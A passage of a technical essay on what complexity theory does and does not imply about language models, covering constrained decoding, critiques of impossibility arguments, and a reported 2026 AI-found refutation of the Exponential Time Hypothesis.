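| true, true, true | 20 | 12.5 |

The program makes its first error at $p_1$, which it sets to true half the time. Three of the five satisfying assignments set $p_1$ to true, so the correct probability is 3/5. A perfect verifier of partial solutions would not fix this, because it determines only whether a branch contains a solution, not how many. The correct probabilities are ratios of solution counts, which is why exact constrained decoding is #P-hard in general. Systems trained to fill gaps avoid this calculation by learning a new distribution, which may differ from the original model's.

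### Filtering a model's output

Another approach is to let the model write freely and discard the texts that fail a test. If $a(y)$ is the probability of text $y$ and $b(y)$ is 1 for texts that pass and 0 for the others, the filtered distribution is

$$g(y) = \frac{a(y)\,b(y)}{\sum_{y'} a(y')\,b(y')}.$$

Keeping only the outputs of a model $a$ that pass a test $b$ gives a filtered distribution $g$. Kim, Thonet and colleagues (2024) prove in *Guaranteed Generation from Large Language Models* that if P ≠ NP, then for some polynomial-time $a$ and $b$, no polynomial-time autoregressive model has exactly the distribution $g$. In their proof, $a$ writes a problem and a proposed solution, and $b$ checks the solution. An autoregressive model with distribution $g$ would have to compute whether any solution existed as soon as it had written the problem.

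For such a pair, no amount of fine-tuning can reproduce the filter exactly. Fine-tuning also can't guarantee that every text passes, because the usual formula for turning scores into probabilities never gives a token a probability of exactly zero. Forbidding bad tokens does guarantee this, but it distorts the distribution as shown above.

Rejection sampling gives exactly the distribution $g$. The program draws complete texts from the original model until one passes the test. As with best-of-$N$, the expected number of attempts depends on how often a text passes. Suppose each text pairs a random formula with an independent random assignment. The assignment satisfies each three-literal clause with probability 7/8, so a text with 10 clauses passes about 26 per cent of the time. With 200 clauses, the program needs about $4\times10^{11}$ attempts on average.

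For the short formulas, a simple loop around the model efficiently samples pairs of formulas and solutions. The program can discard a difficult formula and start again with another. If a user fixes the formula, this is no longer possible, and rejection sampling may need exponentially many attempts.

Kim and colleagues combine the two methods. They first train a model $a'$ to approximate $g$ and then apply rejection sampling to $a'$. If $g'$ is the distribution of the texts that pass and $A$ is the fraction that pass, then

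$$D(g\,\|\,a') = D(g\,\|\,g') - \log_2 A,$$

where $D$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure in bits of how far the second distribution is from the first. Neither term on the right can be negative. If the trained model is within 3 bits of the target, at least one text in eight therefore passes, and the remaining distortion is at most 3 bits. The final output always satisfies the condition, but it doesn't have exactly the right probabilities unless $g'$ equals $g$.

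### Approximate counting with sampled chains of thought

An approximate count is often enough. In 1986, Jerrum, Valiant and Vazirani showed that approximate counting and almost uniform sampling are equally hard, up to a polynomial factor, for problems such as SAT, where fixing one value leaves a smaller problem of the same kind. To sample a solution, we choose each value with a probability proportional to the estimated number of solutions it leaves. In the small formula, this means choosing "true" for $p_1$ about three times in five.

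*To CoT or To Loop?* (Xu and Sato, 2025) applies this to chains of thought. Since a model that samples its reasoning tokens can run randomised algorithms, it can sample solutions almost uniformly wherever a fast randomised counting method exists. One example is counting the ways to pair up two equal groups of people when only some pairs are compatible. Finding the exact count is #P-hard, but a randomised algorithm can estimate it to any desired accuracy in polynomial time. For such conditions, a model could in principle compute nearly correct weights for constrained decoding.

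A trained model won't follow such an algorithm perfectly, so Xu and Sato also consider a weaker one. They assume that for each token of the answer, a sampled line of reasoning leads to a good estimate of the token's probabilities with chance at least $1/2+\gamma$. The program samples $T$ independent lines of reasoning and takes the median of the estimates for each possible token. Since more than half of the estimates are probably close to the truth, the median is too. To fail with probability at most $\delta$ with a vocabulary of $V$ tokens, it is enough to take

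$$T \geq \frac{2}{\gamma^2}\ln\frac{V}{\delta}.$$

With $\gamma=0.1$, $\delta=0.01$ and only two possible values per position, this comes to about 1,060 lines of reasoning for each token of the answer. If the original estimates are accurate enough, a further procedure corrects the remaining errors and produces an almost uniform sample in polynomial time.

Like majority votes, medians help only if the model is already right, or nearly right, often enough. For SAT in general, assuming this is as strong as assuming the conclusion, because a polynomial-time model that met this condition for every satisfiable formula would let us sample satisfying assignments, which would put NP inside BPP.

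## What a complexity class says about a finished model

Complexity classes describe how the time or memory needed to solve a problem grows as inputs get longer without limit. A finished language model has a fixed number of weights and a fixed context window, and people ask it particular questions. Complexity theory is still useful in practice, since cryptographers use it to choose codes that real computers fail to break. The forum post *10 quick takes about AGI* therefore goes too far in concluding that the theory has no practical bearing on the limits of AI or of people. But a result about a complexity class can fail to apply to a finished model for four reasons, and several well-known impossibility arguments fail for one of them.

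### Finite inputs

A model with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens and a window of 256,000 tokens has about $10^{1{,}280{,}000}$ possible inputs. That number is finite, and any yes/no problem restricted to finitely many inputs is in P, because a table of answers solves it in a bounded number of steps. The restricted problem is also in TC0. So we can't show that a model will fail at a task that fits in its window just by showing that the general problem is outside a complexity class that contains the model.

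Deciding who wins from a given Go position is at least as hard as any problem in PSPACE, but that theorem concerns boards of size $n \times n$. People play on a board with 361 points and at most $3^{361}$, or about $2\times10^{172}$, arrangements of stones. We can't infer from the theorem how hard this one board is, let alone how hard it is to beat a person on it. Nathan Myhrvold, a former chief technology officer of Microsoft, once argued that people who work on computationally hard problems would always have work to do, and in the same passage gave chess and Go as AI's most impressive successes. The writer Gwern replies in the essay *Complexity no Bar to AI* that these games are hard in exactly Myhrvold's sense, and that computers already play them better than people.

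A counting argument proves limits for a model of fixed size. A model with a trillion weights of 16 bits each has $1.6\times10^{13}$ bits of weights, so there are at most $2^{1.6\times10^{13}}$ different models of that design. There are $2^{2^{50}}$ ways to assign "yes" or "no" to every string of 50 bits, which is about $2^{1.1\times10^{15}}$. So for nearly all of these assignments, no setting of the weights gives the right answer to every string, however long a chain of thought the model writes with greedy decoding. Instructions in the prompt barely help, since a full context window holds only about four million bits. But the argument doesn't show any particular task that the model must fail, and nearly all the assignments are patternless lists that nobody would ask about.

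Growth rates are still useful for predicting how a procedure will scale. If the compute it needs doubles with every extra variable and 30 variables is about the most it can handle, 40 variables will take about a thousand times as much compute.

### Constants, advice and universal search

An algorithm that takes $2^{n/100}$ steps is exponential and one that takes $n^{10}$ steps is polynomial, yet the exponential one takes fewer steps for every input length from 2 to about 13,700. Big-O notation also leaves out hardware speed and code quality, each of which can change the running time by orders of magnitude.

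A trained model has another advantage that P leaves out, which is the work already done in training. The class P/poly, which appeared earlier as the class of problems that polynomial-size circuits can solve, has an equivalent definition that captures this. A problem $X$ is in P/poly if there are a polynomial-time machine $M$ and a series of strings $a_1, a_2, a_3, \ldots$, of polynomial length, such that

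$$x \in X \iff M(x, a_{|x|}) \text{ accepts.}$$

The string $a_n$ is called advice. Unlike a certificate, which is specific to one input and which the machine checks, advice is the same for all inputs of a given length, and the machine uses it without checking it. Advice also doesn't have to be computable. Suppose the input is a row of $n$ ones and the question is whether the $n$th computer program ever halts. No program can answer this for every $n$, but one bit of advice for each length is enough.

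Advice can also replace randomness. Suppose a sampling model is right on each input with probability at least some fixed number above 1/2, as BPP requires. We can push the chance of error on each $n$-bit input below $2^{-(n+1)}$ by running the model repeatedly and taking a majority vote. There are $2^n$ such inputs, so the chance that a random seed gives a wrong answer on any of them is below 1/2. Some seed must therefore be right on all of them and can serve as the advice, which proves that BPP lies inside P/poly.

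The weights of a model resemble advice in that training computes them once and every later question reuses them. But a finished model's weights are the same for every input length, while advice may change with the length. A single string that is the same for every length adds nothing to P, because we could write it into the program. P/poly is a better match for a series of ever larger models trained for ever longer inputs. At practical lengths, though, stored work can replace a lot of computation: for a question of $n = 10{,}000$ bits, a trillion weights is $n^3$. *Complexity no Bar to AI* gives an example from code-breaking. Some internet systems share the same numbers, so an agency that does a great deal of computation on those numbers can reuse the results to break many keys, with much less computation per key than the usual estimate for breaking one.

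Levin's universal search, published in 1973, shows how much a constant can hide. It finds a satisfying assignment for any satisfiable formula about as fast as the best possible program, up to a constant factor:

1. List all computer programs, and give a program of $\ell$ bits a share $2^{-\ell}$ of the computing time. (With a suitable programming language, the shares add up to at most 1.)
2. Run them all on the formula, switching between them.
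3. Whenever one of them prints an assignment, check it against every clause, and stop at the first that passes.

If some program of $\ell$ bits finds satisfying assignments in $t(n)$ steps, universal search needs at most about $2^\ell$ times as long, including the checks. This factor is a constant because it doesn't depend on the formula. So if P = NP, we already have a program that finds a satisfying assignment in polynomial time whenever one exists, although it runs forever on contradictory formulas. But for a useful program of 1,000 bits, the constant is about $10^{301}$.

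If a language model proposes the programs instead, and writes that same program with probability $2^{-20}$, the search takes about a million attempts on average. It has the same growth rate as the first search but is about $10^{295}$ times faster. Much of what training contributes is a speedup of this kind, which no complexity class reflects.

### Worst case, average case and approximation

The travelling salesman problem is to find the shortest round trip through a list of cities. It is NP-hard, so if P ≠ NP, no polynomial-time method finds the shortest tour for every list. According to *Complexity no Bar to AI*, programs have nonetheless solved cases with up to 85,900 cities, and by 2007 they had found a world tour of 1,904,711 places that was within 0.0474 per cent of the shortest possible length.

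This is possible for two reasons. A tour slightly longer than the best is good enough for most purposes, and removing the last fraction of a per cent can take more computation than all the rest. The lists also come from maps and factories, not from an opponent trying to make the program slow. SAT problems that arise in practice can also be much easier than the worst case. The essay cites a planning program that turned one problem into a formula with 19.89 million variables and 69.99 million clauses, then found a plan in 14.5 seconds, not counting the translation, without undoing a single choice. Quicksort, a popular sorting method, has a worse worst case than merge sort ($n^2$ steps against $n \log n$) but is usually faster.

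Accepting approximate answers, or solving only typical cases, does not always make a hard problem easy. A random assignment satisfies on average 7/8 of the clauses of a 3-SAT formula if each clause has three different variables. Johan Håstad proved that guaranteeing a result better than 7/8 by any fixed margin is NP-hard, even on formulas that can be satisfied completely, so no polynomial-time method can do it unless P = NP. Some problems also seem to be hard on average, such as factoring products of large random primes. Cryptographers need such problems, because a code that was hard to break only in rare cases would be useless.

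Anyone who argues that a model will fail at a task because the task is NP-hard must also assume that the cases people pose are among the hard ones and that only an exact answer is acceptable.

### Expressivity and learnability

A pseudorandom function $f$ takes a secret key $k$ and an input $x$ and returns a bit that looks random. Anyone with the key can compute $f_k(x)$ with a small circuit, so a modest network with the right weights can compute it too. If the function is secure, no efficient algorithm without the key can predict the bit for a new input noticeably better than chance, even given polynomially many examples of inputs and outputs. An efficient training method is such an algorithm, so it can't find the right weights from these examples, even though they exist.

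Intuitively, this is because training improves a network through small changes, each of which should make its predictions a little better. A network that computes all but one internal step of a pseudorandom function correctly still predicts no better than chance, so its predictions can't improve gradually.

A network could learn the function if each example included the key and the intermediate steps, because it could then learn the steps one at a time, much as Li and colleagues' small transformers learned to combine permutations by writing out partial results. A claim that a function is unlearnable therefore has to specify the training data. If no setting of the weights can compute the function, no data will help, so a claim about expressivity can leave the data out.

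### The argument from the cost of a single step

Sikka and Sikka (2025), in *Hallucination Stations On Some Basic Limitations of Transformer-Based Language Models*, argue that language models must fail at every task that requires more than a certain amount of computation. They start from the fact that a transformer does the same amount of work on every input of the same length. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small open model, performed 109,243,372,873 arithmetic operations on any prompt of 17 tokens, whether the task was to explain renewable energy or solve an equation. For a prompt of $N$ tokens, each represented as a vector of $d$ numbers, they give the number of operations as $O(N^2 \cdot d)$. They conclude that the model can't carry out a task that needs more steps than this, and that any right answer it gives is an accident.

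They state as a theorem that a language model, or an agent built on one, will unavoidably hallucinate if its prompt has length $N$ and contains a task of complexity $O(n^3)$ or higher, with $n < N$. The proof relies on the time hierarchy theorem of Hartmanis and Stearns, which shows that machines with sufficiently more time can solve strictly more problems. Their examples of such tasks are listing every string of $k$ tokens, multiplying matrices, and checking whether another agent has found the shortest travelling salesman tour.

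They also reply to the objection that reasoning models write thousands of tokens before they answer. They argue that this shouldn't help, because the basic operation still performs the same limited amount of computation and the number of reasoning tokens allowed is far smaller than many tasks require. In support, they cite a study by Apple in which reasoning models failed on harder puzzles. They accept that several models working together can do more than one, and they present their work as a reason to use models carefully and combine them with more rigorous methods.

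A single pass does a limited amount of work, and the TC0 bound is more restrictive still, because it also limits how many operations can follow one another. But the model runs one pass for each token, so the total running time grows with the length of the response, and the time hierarchy theorem applies to that total. An ordinary processor also does only a small, fixed amount of work per step, and what it can compute depends on how many steps it takes.

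A correct version of the argument would set a minimum length for the response. Merrill and Sabharwal show that a chain of $t$ tokens can do at most about $t^2 + n^2$ steps of computation, so a problem that needs $n^3$ steps needs at least about $n^{1.5}$ tokens. For $n = 1000$, that is about 32,000 tokens, ignoring constants and logarithms, and experimenters already allow models several times that many. Needing cubic time therefore does not by itself put a problem out of reach. The argument about token budgets does hold for tasks that need exponentially many steps, but it applies equally to every other computer with a limited budget.

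The matrix example has a different fault. Two $n \times n$ matrices have $2n^2$ entries, so a prompt that spells them out has a length $N$ of at least $2n^2$ tokens. The schoolbook method needs $n^3$ multiplications, which is at most $(N/2)^{1.5}$ and therefore less than $N^2$, so the task doesn't exceed Sikka and Sikka's threshold even for one pass. They distinguish $n$ from $N$, but their theorem requires only that $n < N$, which doesn't ensure that $n^3$ exceeds $N^2$.

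Multiplying matrices also doesn't require $n^3$ steps. Volker Strassen found a method in 1969 that takes about $n^{2.81}$, and later methods have lower exponents. The running time of a familiar algorithm gives an upper bound on a problem's difficulty. To show that a model can't solve the problem, we need a lower bound, which is much harder to prove. Sikka and Sikka make the same mistake when they treat counting the strings of length $k$ as a variant of listing them. Any method takes exponential time to list all $n^k$ strings, but counting them only requires calculating $n^k$, which takes a few multiplications.

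The tour example shows how large the difference can be. For 20 cities there are $19!/2$ possible round trips, or about $6\times10^{16}$, which Sikka and Sikka round up to $10^{17}$. They say that a checker must compare the proposed tour with every one of them if it may not use precomputed bounds, heuristics or approximations. But a method from the early 1960s, dynamic programming, gives the exact answer without any of these. Fix a home city. For each set $S$ of other cities and each city $j$ in $S$, let $C(S,j)$ be the length of the shortest path that leaves home, visits everything in $S$ and ends at $j$. If $S$ has more than one city,

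$$C(S,j) = \min_{i \in S \setminus \{j\}} \big[\, C(S \setminus \{j\},\, i) + d(i,j) \,\big],$$

where $d(i,j)$ is the distance between two cities. The method starts with the smallest sets and works upwards. It saves work because, of all the orders in which a path could visit the same cities and end in the same place, only the shortest can be part of the best tour. It takes about $n^2 2^n$ operations, which for 20 cities is $4\times10^8$, some 145 million times fewer than the number of routes.

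This is less than 1/250 of the operations that Sikka and Sikka measured for a single pass over 17 tokens. This doesn't mean one pass could find the tour, because the operations must happen in a particular order, but a model that can write and run a short program can easily handle 20 cities. The method is still exponential and would need about $4\times10^{21}$ operations for 60 cities. Proving that a tour is the shortest is harder than adding up its length, but the example greatly overstates the computation needed.

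Sikka and Sikka call even a correct answer a hallucination if the model reached it without carrying out the computation properly. Under that definition, no number of correct answers could be evidence against their theorem.

### The argument that human-like behaviour is unlearnable

In *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024) make a more careful argument, which is about training. They imagine an engineer, Dr Ingenia, who wants to build a machine that behaves like a person. Dr Ingenia can draw as many error-free examples as time allows from a distribution $\mathcal{D}$ of situations $s$ and the behaviours $b$ that people show in them. The engineer may use any learning method, including ones nobody has invented yet, and a suitable program is guaranteed to exist.

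The standard for success is low. Let $B$ be the set of all behaviours and $B_s$ the set of those that a person might show in situation $s$. The engineer must find a program, no longer than some limit $K$, for an algorithm $A$ such that

$$\Pr_{s \sim \mathcal{D}_n}\big[A(s) \in B_s\big] \;\geq\; \frac{|B_s|}{|B|} + \epsilon(n).$$

Here $n$ is the length of the description of a situation, and $\epsilon(n)$ only has to be at least one over some polynomial in $n$. If half of all behaviours would pass as human and $n$ is 1,000, a success rate of 50.1 per cent could be enough. The engineer only has to succeed with a probability that is also at least one over a polynomial.

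Van Rooij and colleagues call this task AI-by-Learning and prove that it is intractable. They use a problem called Perfect-vs-Chance, which concerns inputs that each have a label of 0 or 1. We can draw labelled examples, and we know in advance that one of two things is true. Either some efficient program of size at most $k$ always predicts the label, or no program of that size does noticeably better than a coin toss. The problem is to find out which. Shuichi Hirahara proved in 2022 that this is NP-hard. The rest of the proof turns a learner into a way of telling the two cases apart:

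1. Suppose a fast learning method solves AI-by-Learning. Give it examples from the Perfect-vs-Chance distribution, treating inputs as situations and labels as behaviours.
2. Test the program it produces on fresh examples.
3. Repeat this polynomially many times and keep the program with the best score.
4. If that program does clearly better than chance, answer that a perfect program exists. Otherwise answer that none does.

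If a perfect program exists, the learner will almost certainly find something better than chance in one of its attempts, and otherwise it won't find anything better than chance. The procedure would therefore solve an NP-hard problem in randomized polynomial time, which most theorists consider impossible.

Van Rooij and colleagues conclude from this that any AI system built in the next few decades will be a "decoy" that differs greatly from people and goes wrong in exponentially many situations. They say that modelling the mind part by part wouldn't help, because either the parts or combining them would be intractable. They also conclude that human-level AI can't be inevitable, since anyone who claims a search is bound to succeed must have a tractable procedure for it.

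Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, locates the error in the first step of the proof. The proof assumes a learner that works on human behaviour, but applies it to the Perfect-vs-Chance distribution, which has nothing to do with people. A learner could succeed on human behaviour and fail on this distribution. The proof works only if the learner succeeds on every distribution that a polynomial-time program can sample, and the appendix to the original paper assumes a method that learns regardless of the distribution. The proof therefore shows only that no efficient method can learn every efficiently computable function. Computer scientists have known this, at least in outline, since the 1980s, and the pseudorandom functions described above are an example.

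To show that the argument must be flawed, Guerzhoy replaces human behaviour with ImageNet, a large set of labelled photographs. The mathematics stays the same because the proof uses no property of human behaviour. The proof would therefore show that learning to classify these photographs is intractable, though neural networks have done it well since 2012. The same would be true of learning to tell dark pictures from bright ones. Guerzhoy compares the reasoning to calling a particular formula hard because SAT is NP-complete, without looking at the formula, which a fast method can solve if each clause has only two literals.

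Van Rooij and colleagues' result isn't a lower bound on the difficulty of the original task, because they gave their hypothetical engineer, Dr Ingenia, a harder task, learning an arbitrary distribution. They describe the result as a lower bound on the real difficulty because they also gave Dr Ingenia better conditions than any real engineer has.

The distribution is not completely arbitrary, since a polynomial-time program must be able to sample from it. Guerzhoy reports that van Rooij has stressed this condition, but it excludes too little to work as a defence. A fast program can produce a great deal of behaviour that no person ever would, such as endless outputs of a cryptographic hash function.

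A better defence starts from the flexibility of human thought. Van Rooij and colleagues say people can apply arbitrary beliefs to arbitrary new problems and, with pen and paper, compute anything that is computable. If so, human behaviour includes people carrying out every sort of algorithm, perhaps including ones that nobody can learn from examples. Guerzhoy doubts that people carry out arbitrary algorithms rather than variations on known ones. Learning may also be much easier if the data include the written steps. If someone has deliberately removed those steps, predicting the behaviour is like predicting messages encrypted with a secret key. No human observer could do that either, so failing at it doesn't make a machine less human-like.

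The low standard is another problem for the original conclusion. Van Rooij and colleagues say that existing systems must fail to beat chance even by a small margin. Hardly any strings of 100 characters are replies that a person might give to a question, so chance is close to zero. Language models give such replies most of the time, and they pass this test easily in written conversation at any length people have tried. The theorem concerns what happens as $n$ grows without limit, so it can't refute what we observe at those lengths.

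In 2026, *Combining Psychology With Artificial Intelligence*, an article in *Current Directions in Psychological Science*, again described human-like AI as intractable and cited the 2024 proof. Anyone answering Guerzhoy's objection would have to define the distribution of human behaviour mathematically, show that it is hard to learn, and allow for the built-in tendencies of particular learning methods. Convolutional networks, for example, learn natural images easily because their design suits the structure of such images, even though no method is best on all data.

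The argument is right that nobody has proved that machine learning will produce human-level AI, as Guerzhoy agrees, and that success at one kind of learning doesn't guarantee success at others. But a forecast based on trends can be reasonable without a proof that it will come true.

### Five kinds of sceptical argument

*Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism* (Guerzhoy, 2026) sorts objections to language models by the kind of limit they assert. The examples are Guerzhoy's, and some could go in more than one row.

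| Claim about human-level language | Example |
|---|---|
| No computer can produce it | Roger Penrose's argument from Gödel's theorems |
| A computer could produce it, but perhaps not in feasible time | Jerry Fodor's argument from the frame problem |
| It is feasible to produce, but not to learn from the available data | The proof by van Rooij and colleagues |
| Language models can't represent what it requires | The "stochastic parrots" comparison |
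| It isn't computation at all | Emily Bender and Alexander Koller's claim that text alone can't teach meaning |

Gödel showed that any consistent formal system with enough arithmetic can't prove some true statements, and Penrose argues that human understanding isn't limited in this way. The frame problem is to work out which of one's beliefs a new event affects. It is intractable in general, but people don't solve it perfectly either, so Guerzhoy treats Fodor's argument as a conjecture about what language might require. Guerzhoy takes the phrase "stochastic parrots" to compare language models with $n$-gram models, which choose each word based only on the last few. Such a model can't add two numbers of arbitrary length, whatever its training data. The theorems on chains of thought show that transformers aren't limited in the same way.

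By this classification, Sikka and Sikka's argument is about representation, because they hold that no setting of the weights would be enough. Guerzhoy finds that many of the other arguments are about learnability, even when they seem to be about something stronger. Further training could refute such claims. In 2020 Bender and Koller predicted that GPT-2 could not complete "Three plus five equals", and argued that no model trained purely on text could. GPT-2's successor, GPT-3, could do such sums.

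Guerzhoy also questions whether sceptics who believe that the mind is physical are entitled to assume P ≠ NP. Suppose that producing organisms with human-level language is computationally intractable if P ≠ NP. Physical processes on Earth produced such organisms, so either P = NP or something exponentially unlikely happened here, and we exist to notice it only because it happened. Guerzhoy would rather accept P = NP, which only a minority of theorists believe, than such an improbable event.

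An easier response is to drop the assumption that producing such organisms is intractable. Human evolution is also a single event of finite size, so we can't call it exponentially unlikely without saying what quantity is growing. Van Rooij and colleagues could add that their theorem doesn't apply to evolution, which didn't learn by sampling human behaviour. The argument is most effective against the broader claim that no feasible physical process could produce human-level language, because evolution has produced it.

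### Does intractability limit an advantage over people?

Even if AI systems can match people, hard problems might keep them from getting far ahead. *Complexity no Bar to AI* reconstructs this argument from posts by the technologist Ramez Naam. According to the argument, most tasks that matter are NP-hard or worse, so anyone can solve only small cases of them. The best solver will therefore handle only slightly larger cases than everyone else, which will bring slightly greater rewards, with only small effects in the long run.

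This argument has some merit. If a task with $n$ variables takes $2^n$ steps, a thousand times more computing power lets a solver handle only 60 variables instead of 50. Naam similarly argues that if the difficulty of designing an AI grows with the square of its intelligence, an AI twice as intelligent as the team that built it could design a successor only 70 per cent as intelligent as itself. Gwern replies that the AI could match its own intelligence by simply copying itself.

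The essay rejects every step of this argument. Real tasks are rarely worst cases that demand exact answers, and people can often change the task. For example, a warehouse robot with poor vision can follow lines painted on the floor. People and machines in the same complexity class can differ by large constant factors, and a capable system can acquire more hardware. Aaronson, whom the essay quotes, points out that P ≠ NP would limit brains as well as computers. We therefore can't infer from it which will be ahead, and machines would need only better rules of thumb to outdo us.

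Small advantages can also have large effects in competition. Gwern compares Magnus Carlsen's peak chess rating of about 2882 with the 3358 of Komodo, a leading program in 2016. The standard rating formula gives Komodo an expected score of 0.94 per game. If this were its chance of winning each game, with no draws, it would win a five-game match 99.8 per cent of the time. Chess on an $n \times n$ board is at least as hard as anything in NP, but a program can still play much better than the best human. Gwern makes a similar point about brains. A human brain has about 113 times as many neurons as a cat's, and although each added neuron presumably brought less than the one before, the consequences for the planet were enormous.

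Keith Adams argued the opposite in an article published by the investment firm Pebblebed in April 2026. He claims that intractable problems are common enough in nature to limit AI systems just as they limit people, and uses cryptography as his model. But cryptographers choose problems that seem hard in almost every case, and problems found in nature are not selected this way. Cryptographers' confidence also rests on unproved assumptions, and AI systems have since refuted some well-known assumptions of this general kind.

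Adams's argument is stronger for chaotic systems, in which small errors grow exponentially. If the errors in a forecast double every two days, measurements a thousand times more precise extend it by only 20 days. A machine might therefore be far better than people at building instruments and still forecast hardly any further ahead. An extra 20 days would be worth little to someone planning next year's harvest, but a great deal to someone trading grain against people who don't have the forecast.

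## Claims that rest on hardness assumptions, some now refuted

Many of the limits on language models described so far depend on unproven assumptions. We can show that a system stays within a complexity class without any assumption, by adding up the computation it does. But we usually need an assumption such as TC0 ≠ NC1 or P ≠ NP to show that it can't solve some problem, because theorists have few ways to prove that a problem is hard. A bound with a definite exponent, such as "this takes about $n^2$ steps", needs a hypothesis about the running time of one particular problem.

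| Claim | Assumption | Status of the assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Chains of polynomial length stay within P | None | |
| A constant-precision pass can't compute parity | None | |
| A log-precision pass can't track five shuffled cups | TC0 ≠ NC1 | Open |
| Some filtered distributions have no fast autoregressive model | P ≠ NP | Open |
| Attention over $n$ tokens takes about $n^2$ steps | Strong Exponential Time Hypothesis | Refuted, October 2026 |

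A claim whose assumption fails loses its proof, but it may still be true.

### Two hypotheses about satisfiability

P ≠ NP would imply that 3-SAT takes more than polynomial time, but it would not rule out an algorithm with $n^{\log n}$ steps. In 1999 Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi proposed the stronger Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH), which states that, for some constant $\delta > 0$, every algorithm for 3-SAT needs at least $2^{\delta n}$ steps on the worst formulas with $n$ variables.

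In $k$-SAT, clauses have up to $k$ literals. The Strong Exponential Time Hypothesis (SETH) is the conjecture that for every $\varepsilon > 0$ there is a $k$ such that no algorithm solves $k$-SAT in $2^{(1-\varepsilon)n}$ steps. If SETH is true, the advantage over trying every assignment shrinks to nothing as clauses get longer. SETH implies ETH.

The tracking page *Solve 3-SAT faster than O(1.307^n)* listed the 3-SAT record in August 2026 as about $1.307^n$ steps. That is $2^{0.386n}$, or about $10^{35}$ steps for 300 variables, compared with $2\times10^{90}$ for trying every assignment. Decades of work had lowered the constant in the exponent, but not to zero. In Computational Complexity's *The Moral Hazard of Avoiding Complexity Assumptions* (2016), Lance Fortnow wrote that we can't be fully confident of assumptions like SETH, but that computer scientists were unlikely to disprove them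 soon. In The Standard's *Shock, vindication, regret*, Ryan Williams of MIT, a well-known sceptic, describes feeling vindicated by the refutation.

### The refutation

On 26 October 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each announced an algorithm that counts the satisfying assignments of a $k$-SAT formula, for any fixed $k$, in

$$2^{O(n \log\log n/\sqrt{\log n})}$$

steps, times a polynomial in the size of the formula. The ratio $\log\log n/\sqrt{\log n}$ goes to zero as $n$ grows, so the exponent eventually falls below $\delta n$ for every positive $\delta$. ETH is therefore false, and SETH with it.

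Both companies date the discovery to 16 October. Anthropic reports that an internal Claude model found the core algorithm in 14 million tokens of output with no human input. Enter.co's *OpenAI dice que su IA refutó la Hipótesis del Tiempo Exponencial* reports that OpenAI verified its model's proof the next day in Lean, a language that lets a program check every step. Anthropic's result also has a Lean version. OpenAI called its manuscripts a form of raw research data in *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding*, and it recruited Impagliazzo, Paturi and Williams to organise the study of these manuscripts. Simpler proofs followed within days, and Cook (2026) reported another a month later in *An elementary refutation of ETH*.

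In *Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm*, Majdoddin (2026) explains that Anthropic's method turns a 3-SAT formula into a network of $K$ nodes, each joined to all the others. Roughly, each node stands for a group of clauses, and each connection carries the truth values that two groups must agree on. Each node has a table that contains 1 for the combinations of values that satisfy its clauses and 0 for the rest. If we fix all the values and multiply the matching entries from all the tables, we get 1 when every clause holds and 0 otherwise. Adding these products over all possible values gives the number of satisfying assignments.

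With $S$ bits on the connections, the direct method adds up $2^S$ products. A better order of calculation can save a great deal. For example, take

$$\Big(\sum_i a_i b_i\Big)\Big(\sum_j c_j d_j\Big)$$

with 1,000 terms in each sum. Multiplying out the brackets gives a million terms, but computing each sum first takes only 2,001 multiplications. For the network of clauses, no single order is cheap enough. The algorithm therefore rewrites the whole sum as many smaller sums, some with a minus sign, and chooses a separate order for each.

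Fischer (2026), in *The Hyperclique Hypothesis is False*, describes a simple identity of this type, which also appears in an appendix to Anthropic's paper. For ordinary numbers it is

$$u_1v_1 + u_2v_2 = u_1v_2 + u_2v_1 + (u_1-u_2)(v_1-v_2).$$

With $u = (3,5)$ and $v = (2,7)$, both sides equal 41. The right side has more terms, so it saves no work when the $u$'s and $v$'s are single numbers. In Fischer's algorithm for a related problem, they are products of matrices, and the new pairing lets the algorithm combine them in an order that takes less computation.

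Anthropic's algorithm then merges groups of nodes and applies the same method to the merged network. Each level of this recursion squares the number of nodes and multiplies the exponent per bit by a constant, $1/\sqrt2$ in one version. After $t$ levels in that version, a network of $K_0$ nodes has grown to $K = K_0^{2^t}$ nodes, and the exponent per bit has shrunk by a factor of $2^{t/2}$. Since $2^t = \log K/\log K_0$, this factor grows like $\sqrt{\log K}$, which produces the square root in the running time. The $\log\log n$ comes from a preliminary step that replaces a formula with many clauses by formulas with few clauses per variable.

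### Why subexponential is not polynomial

We can see how slowly the exponent improves by taking the constant hidden in the $O$ to be 1 and using logarithms to base 2.

| Variables $n$ | Steps, new bound | Steps, $n^{10}$ algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| $2^{16}$ | $2^n = 2^{65{,}536}$ | $2^{160}$ |
| $2^{256}$ | $2^{n/2}$ | $2^{2{,}560}$ |
| $2^{65{,}536}$ | $2^{n/16}$ | $2^{655{,}360}$ |

For 65,536 variables, the bound is no better than trying every assignment. It falls below the old record of $2^{0.386n}$ only when $n$ exceeds about $2^{560}$, which is far more than the roughly $2^{266}$ atoms in the observable universe.

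The real constants are much worse. Majdoddin estimates that Anthropic's algorithm as published would beat older methods for general 3-SAT only above about $2^{2.2\times10^{12}}$ variables, and lowers this threshold to $2^{8.6\times10^{9}}$ with better bookkeeping. For formulas with as many clauses as variables, the threshold drops from $2^{33{,}858}$ clauses to about $2^{420}$. OpenAI's main algorithm is exhaustive search below about $2^{10^{10}}$ variables. Majdoddin also estimates that no algorithm with the same grid structure as Anthropic's can improve on older methods for general 3-SAT below about $2^{6000}$ variables, so tuning the constants will not make the method usable.

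An older, weaker hypothesis has not been refuted. In 1990 Richard Stearns and Harry Hunt conjectured that satisfiability for formulas of total length $L$ can't be solved in $2^{L^{1-\varepsilon}}$ steps, for any $\varepsilon > 0$. The new algorithms are not even as fast as $2^{n^{0.99}}$. In *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH*, Brunner, Demaine and colleagues (2026) show that many bounds derived from ETH still hold under this Satisfiability Hypothesis, with an arbitrarily small loss in the exponent. For instance, ETH ruled out finding a round trip through all $n$ points of a planar graph in $2^{o(\sqrt n)}$ steps, and the Satisfiability Hypothesis rules out doing so in $2^{n^{1/2-\varepsilon}}$ steps.

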